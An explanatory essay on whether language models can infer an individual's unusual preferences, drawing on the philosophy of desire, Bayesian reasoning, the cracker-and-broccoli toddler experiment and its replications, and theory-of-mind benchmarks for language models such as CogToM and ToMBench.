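# Can language models infer what a particular person wants when it differs from the norm?

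## What it means to infer an unusual desire

Suppose a traveller asks a language model to choose a flight from London to Singapore. Most people would want a cheap or quick flight, but this traveller likes to spend a day in a city on the way and chose long stopovers on each of the last three trips. They would pick a flight because it has a nineteen-hour layover, which most people would avoid. A model that works this out from the three earlier bookings has inferred an unusual desire. A model that offers the cheap flight has instead assumed that the traveller wants what people usually want. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without specific training for the task often treat everyone as wanting the cheapest option.

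### Desires, preferences and beliefs

A desire is a mental state of wanting something to be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge for one if she can't, enjoy the thought of it and find her mind drifting back to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories give the central place to pleasure, or to the thing's seeming good. Whichever theory is right, each of the effects in Nora's case is a possible clue for someone trying to infer a desire. But the action-based theory implies that actions can mislead, because what people do depends on what they believe as well as on what they want. A traveller who books a flight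 with a stopover may not want the stopover, and may have wrongly thought the flight was the cheapest.

A preference is a desire for one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. Most experiments offer a choice between options and so measure preferences. Someone who takes crackers over broccoli may like both or not care much for either.

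Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Explaining her search requires both the desire and the belief. When two people want different things, psychologists call their desires discrepant or diverse. Western preschoolers find a task about such desires easier than one about false beliefs, where they must predict what someone who is wrong about the facts will do. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) reviews tests given to language models using a scheme of seven categories of mental understanding, with desires and beliefs as separate categories.

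Philosophers separate beliefs from desires by direction of fit, a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe, John Searle and Lloyd Humberstone. A belief is supposed to match the world, and it is false if it doesn't. The world is supposed to come to match a desire, and if that doesn't happen, the desire is unsatisfied rather than mistaken. Passengers who disagree about when their flight leaves can't all be right, but one can want a day in Istanbul while the other ninety-nine want to fly direct without any of them being wrong.

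Wide agreement is often a good reason to correct someone who disagrees about a fact, but it provides only a starting guess about what a particular person wants. A desire can rest on a false belief. If someone wants the stopover only because they think it saves money, pointing out the error is a kindness. A desire could also be mistaken in itself, on the theory that to desire something is to believe it is good. Even then, it would be mistaken because the thing is not good, and the number of other people who want the thing would not settle whether it is good.

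### Unusual compared with what

A desire can be unusual compared with several things. One is the majority's preference, which the traveller's wish departs from because most people want fewer stops. Another is a stereotype, meaning what people assume about members of some group. Many people would expect a backpacking student to want a long stopover, but not a company lawyer. A third is a custom, meaning a shared rule about what one should do. An employee who wants to fly business class may be going against the office's custom while wanting what most colleagues secretly want. The last is the model's default, which is whatever the model chooses or assumes when it has no information about the person.

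"The norm" can mean a stereotype, a custom, what most people want, or the model's default, and these can differ. A stereotype can be false of most of the group, and a custom can survive although few people enjoy following it. The model's default might match what the majority wants or might be an accident of training. A model that correctly infers what a user wants when that user defies a stereotype may therefore still fail with one who defies a custom, so researchers need to make clear which of the two they varied.

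Models have defaults of this kind because of how they learn. Text about people is full of what they ask for, buy and complain about, and a model that has learned that travellers complain about layovers will predict such text better than one that hasn't. These defaults help a model give a stranger a sensible answer, but they also mean that it starts every conversation with strong expectations. Those expectations reflect the people who write and are written about, who are not a representative sample of everyone. Later training on people's choices between answers can shift the defaults again.

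In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found signs that these expectations affect models' answers. They built 1,000 simulated users who revealed their preferences only in passing, for instance in an email they wanted polished. Some preferences fitted the stereotype of such a person, some went against it and some did neither. OpenAI models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, gave the answer that suited the user 48.9% of the time for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for anti-stereotypical ones. Jiang and colleagues take this to suggest that the models rely on "population priors", meaning what is common in the population. Their interpretation has some support because they removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the conversation. However, GPT-5 generated and checked the data, so the preferences labelled stereotypical partly reflect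 GPT-5's own idea of a stereotype.

### Inferring, remembering, acting and judging

Getting the traveller the right flight takes four abilities, and a model can have some of them without the rest.

The first is inference, the step from clues to a desire. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) studies it with a task much like the traveller's. Over five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and after each round it learns which flight the user preferred. The user gives each feature a fixed weight, positive, negative or zero, that the model never sees. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) examines three versions of Gemma 2 9B on this task. The version without extra training agreed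 with an ideal reasoner's recommendation about one time in three, roughly the rate expected from random picking. A version trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained to imitate the ideal reasoner agreed 84% of the time. Gemma 2 9B is small by the standards of late 2026, so the one-in-three result is weak evidence about the strongest systems. It does show that a fluent model can lack this ability, and the other two results show that training can supply a good deal of it.

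Inferring a desire differs from remembering it. When Jiang and colleagues cut the conversation history from 128,000 tokens (word pieces) to 32,000 by removing material irrelevant to the user, accuracy did not improve significantly, which suggests that the models had trouble interpreting the clues rather than finding them. Models also have to remember whose desire it was. The same models scored 42.1% on the user's own preferences but only 17.5%, with a wide margin of error, when they had to tell another person's preferences from the user's. Preferences can also change. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses "staleness" for a reply that makes sense only if the user still holds a preference that they have since dropped.

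A model may also have the right information and fail to act on it. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) shows this in a test where the model didn't need to infer or remember the user's preferences. Qwen3-30B had to pick a tool for each request, and the prompt gave percentages summarizing what the user had preferred so far. One version of the prompt included an instruction to pick the tool with the highest percentage unless a stated exception applied. Across four wordings, the model still picked something else on 61–87% of standard requests, and it was right about three times as often when it followed the percentages as when it didn't. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a subtler form of this gap by decoding models' estimates of the user's preferences from their internal activity. In the version that had learned from true choices, those estimates contained more information than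 its recommendations used.

Sometimes a model should not act on a desire even though it has inferred it correctly. Someone who loves stopovers may not want one on the way to a funeral. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* lists as failures both using a known preference in a reply where it does not belong and basing a reply on a guess about the user without saying so. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), giving models a user profile or records of past conversations led them to leave out useful options and amplify social stereotypes. Users can also withdraw permission, and PersonaMem-v2 includes people who ask the chatbot not to remember something they have told it.

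All four failures can lead the model to choose the same wrong flight. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary what the model is given. If the prompt states the desire outright, the model only has to act and judge. If the clues come right before the question, memory hardly matters.

### How much evidence should outweigh the norm

Falling back on the norm is reasonable when a model has no information about a person, because the norm is then the best guess available. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to work out when the norm stops being the best guess.

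Take a population in which 7% of people prefer broccoli to crackers. (The figure borrows loosely from Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, where 93% of toddlers preferred the crackers. Some of the others liked both foods, so the 7% is a supposition.) A stranger tastes the broccoli and looks delighted. Say that a broccoli lover reacts like this with probability 0.9 and a cracker lover, perhaps out of politeness, with probability 0.05. The reaction is then 18 times likelier from a broccoli lover. Among 1,000 people there are 70 broccoli lovers, of whom 63 look delighted, and 930 cracker lovers, of whom 46.5 do on average. The probability that the delighted stranger prefers broccoli is

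63 / (63 + 46.5) ≈ 0.58.

A reaction that is 18 times more likely under one hypothesis raises that hypothesis's probability from 7% to only 58%, because cracker lovers are so much more common to begin with. This first reaction moves the odds from 7:93 to about 1.35:1. A second, independent reaction of the same kind multiplies the odds by 18 again, to about 24:1, which is a probability of 96%.

The word "independent" matters here. If the stranger is being nice to the cook, the politeness that produced the first smile will produce the second one too, and the second adds little. The starting figure matters as well, and so does the strength of each clue:

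| Share who want it beforehand | How much likelier the clue is from someone who wants it | After one clue | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 18 times | 58% | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18 times | 15% | 77% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 7% | 2 times | 13% | 23% | 38% | 55% |

The bottom row is probably closer to ordinary conversation, where people give hints and rarely show obvious facial reactions to food. Four independent hints, each twice as likely to come from a broccoli lover, raise the probability that the person loves broccoli to just over half.

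A clue to what someone wants is stronger when other explanations fit it poorly. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box. When the box held only red discs, the children could learn nothing about the squirrel's taste from its choice. When half the toys were red discs, a squirrel with no preference would take five in a row about one time in 32, and when only 18% were, about one time in 5,300. Asked twice which toy the squirrel liked, the children picked the disc an average of 0.96, 1.29 and 1.67 times in the three conditions, respectively. Similarly, a traveller's booking with a stopover is weak evidence that they wanted one if no direct flight was on sale.

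The broccoli calculation also assumes that tastes differ, which a learner might not know yet. Lucas and colleagues compared the hypothesis that everybody has the same preferences with the hypothesis that each person has their own. The first is simpler and explains a handful of choices about as well. Bayesian reasoning then favours it, because the more flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many patterns of choice that never occur. Small, steady differences between people favour the second hypothesis only once enough observations accumulate. So a very young child who expects everyone to like crackers may be reasoning well from little data. This explanation is less plausible for a language model, because its training text is full of people disagreeing about what they want.

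Even with a correct probability, the right choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. If there is a 58% chance that the person wants broccoli, offering it makes sense when both mistakes are equally bad. But if unwanted broccoli would spoil the meal and unwanted crackers would only disappoint, crackers are still the more sensible offer.

A test of whether models can infer unusual desires has to account for this arithmetic. If it supplies one weak clue and marks the typical answer wrong, it penalises sound reasoning. It helps to vary the amount of evidence and see how the answers change, as *LUNAR* (2026) does with logs of users' behaviour. Every model it covers made better predictions with each added record. The strongest gained most from the first record and less from each later one, while the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, hardly improved even with many records. Tsvilodub and colleagues account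 for the arithmetic when they score the flight task. They compare a model's recommendation with the one an ideal reasoner would make from the same rounds, which is not always the flight the user wanted.

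## The cracker-and-broccoli experiment with toddlers

The crackers and broccoli in the calculation above come from an experiment that Repacholi and Gopnik ran in Berkeley, California, to find out how early children understand that other people can want different things. Earlier evidence came from children of about two and a half, who had to follow what an adult told them and answer questions. Children who barely talk cannot do this, so Repacholi and Gopnik needed a test that a toddler could pass by handing something over.

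### What the children saw

Each child sat opposite the experimenter, usually in a high chair. A parent sat slightly behind with a magazine, to look busy if the child turned round for help. After a warm-up game of passing toys back and forth, the experimenter brought out a tray with two bowls, one of Goldfish crackers and one of raw broccoli. The child had 45 seconds to taste both, so the experimenter could see which food the child liked.

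The experimenter then moved the food out of reach and tasted each kind herself. She looked delighted with one for about ten seconds and disgusted with the other for another ten. One of her scripts was "Eww! Crackers! I tasted the crackers! Eww!" She avoided the words "yummy" and "yucky", which only some of the children would have known. Finally, she held out her hand, palm up, midway between the bowls, asked "Can you give me some?" and slid the tray towards the child.

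This request didn't indicate which food she meant, since her face and voice were neutral again and her hand was equally far from both bowls. The child had to work out what she wanted from her earlier reactions. By contrast, a one-year-old who hands over a toy that an adult is reaching for may not realize that the adult wants anything, because the reach already singles out the toy.

### Why there were two conditions

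Repacholi and Gopnik randomly assigned the children to one of two conditions. In the matched condition, the experimenter enjoyed the crackers and grimaced at the broccoli, so her taste agreed with that of nearly every child. In the mismatched condition she enjoyed the broccoli and grimaced at the crackers. A child might follow any of several rules in deciding what to give her:

| What the child does | Matched: she likes crackers | Mismatched: she likes broccoli |
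|---|---|---|
| Gives the food she enjoyed | Crackers (right) | Broccoli (right) |
| Gives the food the child likes | Crackers (right) | Crackers (wrong) |
| Keeps the crackers and gives away the broccoli | Broccoli (wrong) | Broccoli (right) |
| Picks at random | Right half the time | Right half the time |

Only the mismatched condition distinguishes a child who has worked out what the experimenter wants from one who thinks everyone loves crackers, because both give the same answer in the matched condition. The matched condition is still needed, since a selfish child who wants to keep the crackers would pass the mismatched condition but fail the matched one.

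All this depends on the children preferring crackers, as 93% of them did at the start and 92% did after watching the experimenter. Her reaction could have made some children prefer broccoli, and they would then have given it to her just because they liked it themselves. This may have happened with three of the 159 children, who enjoyed both foods at first and seemed to favour broccoli after seeing her enjoy it, but three is too few to matter. Repacholi and Gopnik also regrouped the nine children whose tastes didn't fit their assigned condition and got the same results.

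### What they gave her

| | 14 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 81 | 78 |
| Gave nothing | 68% | 30% |
| Right, of those who gave something: matched | 72% | 76% |
| Right, of those who gave something: mismatched | 13% | 69% |

The two age groups did about equally well when the experimenter shared their taste. When she didn't, 87% of the 14-month-olds who responded gave her the crackers that had just disgusted her, compared with 31% of the 18-month-olds. Of the 26 younger children who gave anything, 20 gave crackers, so they were fairly consistent, even though their 54% accuracy across both conditions looks like guessing.

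But 68% of the younger group gave nothing, which weakens the result considerably. The 87% comes from seven children out of eight, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to nearly 100%. Giving nothing was also more common in the mismatched condition (81%) than in the matched one (54%). Repacholi and Gopnik attribute much of the failure to give to shyness or reluctance to share, since about a quarter of the 14-month-olds had offered no toys in the warm-up game either. But shyness doesn't explain the difference between the conditions. They suggest that some children noticed the experimenter wanting something unappealing, couldn't make sense of it and did nothing.

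If that is right, the children who dropped out may be the ones who were starting to see that tastes differ, and the 87% figure overstates how much 14-month-olds project their own tastes onto others. The experiment still supports a more modest finding, that only one of the 42 children of that age in the mismatched condition gave the experimenter broccoli.

Most of the 18-month-olds responded, about equally often in both conditions, but their success depended heavily on age. Repacholi and Gopnik split the group at its median age of 18.27 months. In the mismatched condition, the younger half erred 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the older half erred 8% of the time, or one child in 12. The well-known claim that toddlers understand other people's desires at 18 months therefore depends a lot on a dozen children who were slightly older than that. Repacholi and Gopnik call 18 months a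 transition point.

Six of the 18-month-olds held out food and then snatched it back. They did this only with the food they liked themselves, and only when the experimenter wanted it too. Repacholi and Gopnik think these children knew what she wanted but didn't want to give it up.

### Could they pass without thinking about desires?

Perhaps the older children had simply noticed that broccoli made this woman smile and wanted to see the smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the 14-month-olds and the younger 18-month-olds could have done the same and didn't. This isn't very convincing, because older children may just be better at remembering which food went with the smile. Their stronger reply is that the children found the disgusted face more interesting than the happy one, and laughed at it, so a child who wanted to see a reaction again should have given her the food that disgusted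 her.

Another possibility is that the 18-month-olds thought the experimenter was only pretending to like broccoli. Repacholi and Gopnik can't rule this out completely, but they find it unlikely. She actually ate the broccoli, whereas even very young children don't try to eat things they are pretending are food. Toddlers of this age are also only beginning to pretend in simple ways, such as using a block as a car, and pretending to enjoy something nasty is much more complicated. And if they had thought she was pretending, they would have had to decide whether she was asking for her pretend favourite or her real one. That should have made the mismatched condition harder, but they did not do significantly worse in it.

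A child could also pass by thinking that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, as Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*.

Repacholi and Gopnik were cautious about how far their finding extends, because tastes in food may be a special case and disgust may be an unusually clear signal. They suggest that children may develop a "folk gastronomy" before a "folk psychology", so a toddler who knows that people like different foods might not expect them to like different toys.

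### Attempts to repeat the result

The younger children's failure has held up well. In *Learning to reason about desires*, Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015) gave the mismatched version to 84 infants, nearly all between 14 and 17 months old, as a pre-test for two experiments. They used four pairs of foods, such as celery with rice puffs and cucumber with Cheerios. Twenty-four infants gave the experimenter the food she liked, 52 gave the food she disliked and eight gave nothing. Doan and colleagues excluded another 21 who refused to share in every test, so non-response is still partly a problem, but 52 wrong answers are much better evidence than seven.

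Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, found a similar failure without using food or facial expressions. An actor reached three times for one of two objects, such as a teddy bear rather than a ball. The objects then moved to the child's side of a platform, where the actor could neither see nor reach them, and she held out her hand and asked for help. The 14-month-olds gave her something on 72% of trials. Over four trials, they gave her the object she had reached for an average of 1.28 times and the other one 1.61 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two-year-olds gave the right object 2.78 times and the wrong one 1.56 times, although they did not reliably choose the right one the first time they gave something.

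To check whether the younger children had forgotten what they saw, Hobbs and Spelke showed another group of 14-month-olds the reach between six and twelve times. These children still did not give the right object significantly more often. Yet in a separate experiment, children of the same age looked longer when the actor reached for a new object than when she reached to a new place for the old one. This suggests that they had registered which object she wanted but didn't use that information when she asked for help. They did give her the right object when she could see the objects and was looking and reaching towards one as she asked. So they seem to have trouble using an earlier clue when nothing in the present points to the answer.

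Toddlers' projection of their own tastes probably doesn't fully explain these failures. Hobbs and Spelke didn't set the actor's choice against the child's own favourite, and the 14-month-olds still failed.

The success of the 18-month-olds is less secure. Hobbs and Spelke call it fragile, citing later experiments by Wright and Poulin-Dubois (2012) and by Chiarella and colleagues (2013). In *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind*, Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2018) gave 18-month-olds pairs of tasks meant to measure the same concept, and the children's results on the two tasks did not agree. We would expect a child who has the concept to show it on both.

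Parents' reports also put the ability much later. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, asked the parents of about a thousand children under four whether their child understands that other people might like broccoli even if the child doesn't. They estimated from the answers that a quarter of children understand this at 22–23 months, half at 28–29 months and three quarters at 32–33 months. Parents may notice only once the child can talk about it, so their answers don't refute the laboratory result, but they make it hard to believe that most children use this understanding in daily life from 18 months. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) still gives 18 months as the age of the first step in the development of theory of mind.

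### How a child might learn that tastes differ

Lucas and colleagues explain the change between 14 and 18 months as the shift described earlier, from the hypothesis that everyone is alike to the hypothesis that each person has their own tastes. To see how the first hypothesis could produce the wrong offer in the broccoli test, one needs their rule for how preferences lead to choices. Each option has a utility *u*, a number for how much the person values it, and the probability that the person picks option *i* is

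P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. Someone who values broccoli one unit more than crackers will take the broccoli 73% of the time, and with a gap of two units the figure is 88%. A learner who sees the choices can work backwards to the utilities with Bayes' rule.

The two hypotheses differ in which choices count as evidence about what the experimenter wants. If everyone has the same utilities, every choice the child has ever seen counts. Lucas and colleagues assume that a child sees ten times as many of its own choices as of other people's, so the child's own love of crackers outweighs the experimenter's one choice of broccoli. If each person has their own utilities, only the experimenter's choice counts, and the child should expect her to want broccoli.

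A child who is unsure which hypothesis is true should average the two predictions. Let *w* be the probability the child gives to the hypothesis that everyone is alike:

P(she wants broccoli) = *w* × P(broccoli if all are alike) + (1 − *w*) × P(broccoli if tastes differ).

For illustration, suppose the two probabilities on the right are 0.1 and 0.7. A child with *w* = 0.9 then puts the chance that the experimenter wants broccoli at 0.16, which rises to 0.40 at *w* = 0.5 and 0.64 at *w* = 0.1. So a child who becomes surer that people differ can switch from offering crackers to offering broccoli without learning anything more about the experimenter.

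The simulations roughly reproduce the children's behaviour. However, they predict that very young children become more likely to offer crackers before they become less likely to, and Repacholi and Gopnik's results show no such rise. The fit improves if the simulated child starts out 90% sure that everyone is alike. The fit shows that a rational learner could go through this change, but it is weak evidence that children do, because Lucas and colleagues picked the simulated family's tastes by hand and had only two age groups to match.

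The model's predictions about other experiments are more informative. It predicts that a child halfway through the change should respond to stronger evidence of an unusual taste. Ma and Xu (2011) showed 16-month-olds a person who took a boring toy six times. The children later offered her a boring toy 44% of the time if exciting toys had outnumbered boring ones, compared with 9% if only boring toys had been available. Lucas and colleagues count this in the model's favour, but Hobbs and Spelke describe the same experiment as showing that 22-month-olds reliably tell the two situations apart and 16-month-olds do not.

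The model also implies that children who see more disagreement should pass the broccoli test earlier. Repacholi and Gopnik found no advantage for children with siblings, who ought to see plenty of disagreement. But few children in their sample had siblings, so this is only weak evidence against the model.

### Teaching infants that people disagree

Doan, Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues tested the prediction directly. They divided 40 infants who had failed the pre-test into two groups of 20. One group watched two experimenters disagree. One experimenter took toy dogs out of a jar with delight and toy trucks with disgust, and the other did the reverse. One of them also disagreed with the infant about a pair of foods. The other group saw the same toys and foods, but the experimenters agreed with each other and with the infant.

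Right after the training, the infants were tested with foods they hadn't yet seen in the session, and seven of the 20 in each group gave the experimenter the food she liked. The next day, 15 of the 20 who had seen disagreement did so, compared with seven of the 20 who had seen agreement. Doan and colleagues hadn't predicted that the difference would appear only on the second day. They suggest that the first test may have served as another example of disagreement, or that a night's sleep helped the infants absorb what they had seen.

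The infants who had seen disagreement might only have learned to always give people the opposite of what they themselves liked. To check this, Doan and colleagues put 20 more infants through the same training, but on the second day the experimenter liked the same food as the infant. Infants following that rule would now have given her the food they disliked. Seven of the 20 did so, compared with 15 of the 20 in the first experiment, a statistically significant difference. The other 13 gave her the food she liked, although 13 out of 20 isn't reliably better than chance.

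This is the best evidence that experience of disagreement causes the change, but it is weak. The effect appeared in only one of the two tests, the groups were small, and Doan and colleagues say the result needs replicating. The infants also did not reliably remember which experimenter had liked which toy, so if they learned anything, it was probably the general point that people like different things.

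### What a test for machines should copy

A version of this test for language models should begin by finding out what the model favours by default, as Repacholi and Gopnik first found out which food each toddler preferred. An experimenter who assumes the default may label a trial mismatched when the model's default answer is already correct.

The test also needs both matched and mismatched trials, scored separately. If the right answer is always the unusual one, a model or a child can do well by picking the unusual option every time. Hoicka and colleagues included the broccoli task in a set of laboratory tests but used only mismatched trials, so a child who kept the crackers and gave away the broccoli scored a point.

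The clue to Anna's preference should come before a neutral request, which is harder to arrange in writing than in person. The text should describe what Anna did with the two bowls rather than state that she loves broccoli.

Refusals also need to be counted separately for each condition. A model that declines to guess, or asks Anna which food she would like, has not made the same mistake as one that hands her crackers. If it declines or asks more often when her taste is unusual, that difference is itself a result, as it was with the 14-month-olds.

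Toddlers tire quickly, and Repacholi and Gopnik got at most one scored answer from each child, which is a noisy measure. In Doan and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 40 infants who had failed the pre-test passed on their next attempt, regardless of which training they had received. A language model can answer thousands of versions with different foods, people and clues. This variety is especially important because the 1997 experiment is famous, and its results are probably in the model's training data.

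The versions should also separate how often someone has chosen a thing from how consistently they choose it. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a puppet picked toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had chosen B more often in total, so a model that only counts mentions would pick B, but 86% of the four-year-olds correctly said that the puppet preferred A.

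## The same food test given to language models

In January 2026, Tong, Yue and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *CogToM*, which tested 22 language models on 46 kinds of task about other people's minds. One of these, the "Yummy-yucky Task", is a written version of Repacholi and Gopnik's cracker-and-broccoli test. On average, the models got only about 60% of its questions right, although the people who checked the questions never disagreed about an answer.

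### How Tong and colleagues made the questions

The team turned each psychological test into a short scene followed by one or more multiple-choice questions, each with four options, one of them correct. For each task, they wrote five to ten sets of scenes and questions by hand and used these to write a detailed prompt. GPT-5.1 then produced many more sets in Chinese, along with the answers. One member of the team checked that the new scenes fitted the task, and another sent poor batches back for GPT-5.1 to redo.

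Next, two annotators from a rotating group of 42 graduate students in philosophy and AI independently answered each question and flagged it if it seemed badly written. If their answers didn't match GPT-5.1's, or if either of them had flagged the question, another expert discussed it with them and revised or dropped it. Finally, the team removed duplicates, translated everything into English with Baidu's translation service, and checked the translations by hand.

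The finished food task has 112 questions. The annotators always agreed with each other and with GPT-5.1, and they flagged no problems. This is good evidence that the questions are clear, because the annotators did find problems elsewhere. In a task about persuading someone who wants something different, they always agreed with each other but matched GPT-5.1's answers on only 83% of questions. However, the annotators had studied a description and a worked example of each task, so they knew what to look for. An untrained person might do slightly worse.

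### Ayaka and the broccoli

In the sample question, "you" watch Ayaka try three foods. She looks disgusted by the carrot and says it's bad, smiles at the broccoli and says it's delicious, and grimaces at the cookie. Later she holds out her hand and asks for a little more. You love cookies but dislike broccoli and carrots, and you must choose which food to hand her from broccoli, cookies, carrot and orange.

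The right answer is broccoli. In the question, "you" like cookies, as most people do, so a model could choose them for either reason. Neither "you" nor Ayaka likes the carrot, and the orange doesn't appear in the scene.

This is close to what the toddlers saw, including the neutral request at the end. But the inference is easier here because Ayaka nearly states her preference. The scene is also only a few sentences long, so the model has little to remember. If it fails, the problem is probably in how it uses what it has just read.

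Tong and colleagues define the task so that Ayaka's taste always differs from "yours", so no question tests a case where the two match. A model could improve its score with the rule "never give her what you like". In the sample question, this rules out the cookies. If the model also ignores the orange, which nobody has mentioned, it can guess between broccoli and carrot and be right half the time without considering Ayaka's reactions. The sample question also keeps broccoli as the right answer from the 1997 experiment, so a model trained on accounts of that experiment might repeat that answer.

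### The scores and the age of the models

Tong and colleagues asked the models to answer with only the letter of an option, so the models could not write out any reasoning first. They asked each question five times with the options in different orders, and averaged the results for Chinese and English.

Most models scored between 80% and 95% on the desire tasks as a group, but only 112 of the 944 questions are about giving someone food. More than half of the 944 are about pairs of people who want different things and say so. In one, Luna wants hotpot for her birthday, her twin Lluvia wants steamed fish, and the model has to say where Luna would take the family if she could decide.

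The models averaged about 95% on "Multiple Desires", another task in the group. In its sample question, Tom finds some money and is thinking about how to spend it when his aunt asks him to help pick apples. The right answer is that he will go to the shop afterwards. Most boys with money would do the same, so a model that relies on typical behaviour instead of the description of Tom's thoughts will also get it right. Mixtral-8x7B, a model from 2023, scored nearly 100% on this task but about 65% on the food task.

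The 60% average on the food task is a poor guide to what current models can do. Fifteen of the 22 models date from 2023 or 2024, and at least nine are small, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The overall average would be 60% if the seven models from 2025 had all scored 95% and the other fifteen had averaged about 44%, but it would also be 60% if both groups had averaged 60%.

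Some results suggest that the newer models did better. Across all 46 tasks, the Llama-2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. Annotators also always agreed with the answers GPT-5.1 supplied to the food questions, although it is easier to write a question around a known answer than to answer someone else's question. Tong and colleagues discuss the best models' weaknesses using a different task, about what a person can know from what they have seen. However, they report that most models did markedly worse on the food task than on Multiple Desires, so the difficulty was not limited to one or two of the oldest models.

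Results like these quickly become outdated. In 2023, the best score on one strict test of reasoning about beliefs was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5 and three other recent models have since scored above 60, compared with 87.5 for people, according to *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*.

### Scores worse than guessing

Guessing at random among four options would be right about 25% of the time. Two small models released in 2023 scored lower than that on the food task. Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat got 5%, and Meta's Llama-2-7B got less than 20%.

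Bad luck doesn't explain the 5% score. A model that picked a food at random for each of the 112 questions would score between about 17% and 33% in 95% of cases. Llama-2-7B's score could be bad luck if it was only just below 20%, so it is much weaker evidence. Favoring one letter doesn't explain the low scores either, because Tong and colleagues rotated the options so that the right answer appeared under each letter. A model that always answered A would have scored about 25%.

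So something in the questions must have drawn Qwen-7B-Chat towards wrong answers. Suppose that a model picks one tempting wrong food with probability *p* and otherwise guesses among all four options. It will be right with probability

(1 − *p*) / 4,

which equals 5% when *p* is 0.8. Qwen-7B-Chat did about as badly as a model that falls for the tempting food on four questions out of five and guesses on the fifth.

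The most tempting wrong answer is probably the food that "you" like, which is the cookies in Ayaka's case. The question gives little reason to choose the carrot or the orange. This is a guess from the question's wording, because Tong and colleagues report how often the models were right but not which wrong foods they chose.

Even if the models did choose the cookies, it isn't obvious why. They may have expected Ayaka to share the taste given to "you", or to like cookies because most people do. There is also a duller possibility, which is that they ignored Ayaka and picked the food that the question had just described as enjoyable. Some changes to the sample question would help to tell these apart:

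| Version of the question | Model that follows "your" taste | Model that follows most people's taste | Model that picks the food praised in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| You like cookies, Ayaka likes broccoli (the original) | Cookies (wrong) | Cookies (wrong) | Cookies (wrong) |
| You like broccoli, Ayaka likes cookies | Broccoli (wrong) | Cookies (right) | Broccoli (wrong) |
| As in the original, but your taste comes at the start of the scene | Cookies (wrong) | Cookies (wrong) | Nothing to follow |
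| Ayaka likes broccoli, nothing about your taste | Nothing to follow | Cookies (wrong) | Nothing to follow |

The task requires Ayaka's taste to differ from "yours" but not from most people's. If GPT-5.1 gave "you" an unusual taste in a fair number of scenes, the other person would often have had the ordinary one. A model that always followed the majority would have got those questions right and scored well above 5%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the answers followed the taste given to "you" rather than the majority's, unless "you" nearly always had the ordinary taste. Anyone can check this, since Tong and colleagues released their questions and code.

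Some of the wrong answers may have been objections to the question rather than choices of food. The question describes the chatbot as enjoying cookies, and an older chatbot might reply that it can't eat. If Tong and colleagues counted replies without a valid letter as wrong, such objections would have lowered the chatbot's score. Qwen-7B-Chat scored between 28% and 71% on five other tasks that required the same kind of reply, so it could often follow the format, but it may still have objected to the food questions.

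### Whose taste differs from whose

The toddlers had their own tastes, but Tong and colleagues ask the model to play a role that includes a preference for cookies. That preference may have nothing to do with the model's own default.

This limits what we can conclude when a model fails the food task. If a model gives Ayaka the cookies, another taste mentioned in the text has overridden the evidence about hers, but the model has not necessarily projected a preference of its own onto her. It could make the same mistake as the toddlers just by mixing up two characters, one of whom is called "you".

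Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote an older set of questions, *ToMBench*, that is even further from the original experiment. Its 2,860 questions cover 31 abilities, including understanding discrepant desires. They wrote the questions from scratch because models had already been trained on the famous tests. When they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of a well-known false-belief task, both produced something very close to the published version.

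In the sample question for this ability, Li Hua goes hiking or camping every weekend, while Wang Fang is a quiet librarian who spends her weekends reading and organizing books. Li Hua invites Wang Fang out for the weekend, and the model has to say where he plans to take her. The options are hiking, the library, a sports park and skiing. Hiking fits what we know about Li Hua, though a considerate friend might choose the library.

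Here the model only has to keep two people's tastes apart. Neither taste conflicts with a preference of the model's, and both fit a stereotype, since people expect adventurers to hike and librarians to read. A model that relied entirely on stereotypes could do well on this question, so a good score on similar questions would be weak evidence that a model can infer unusual desires.

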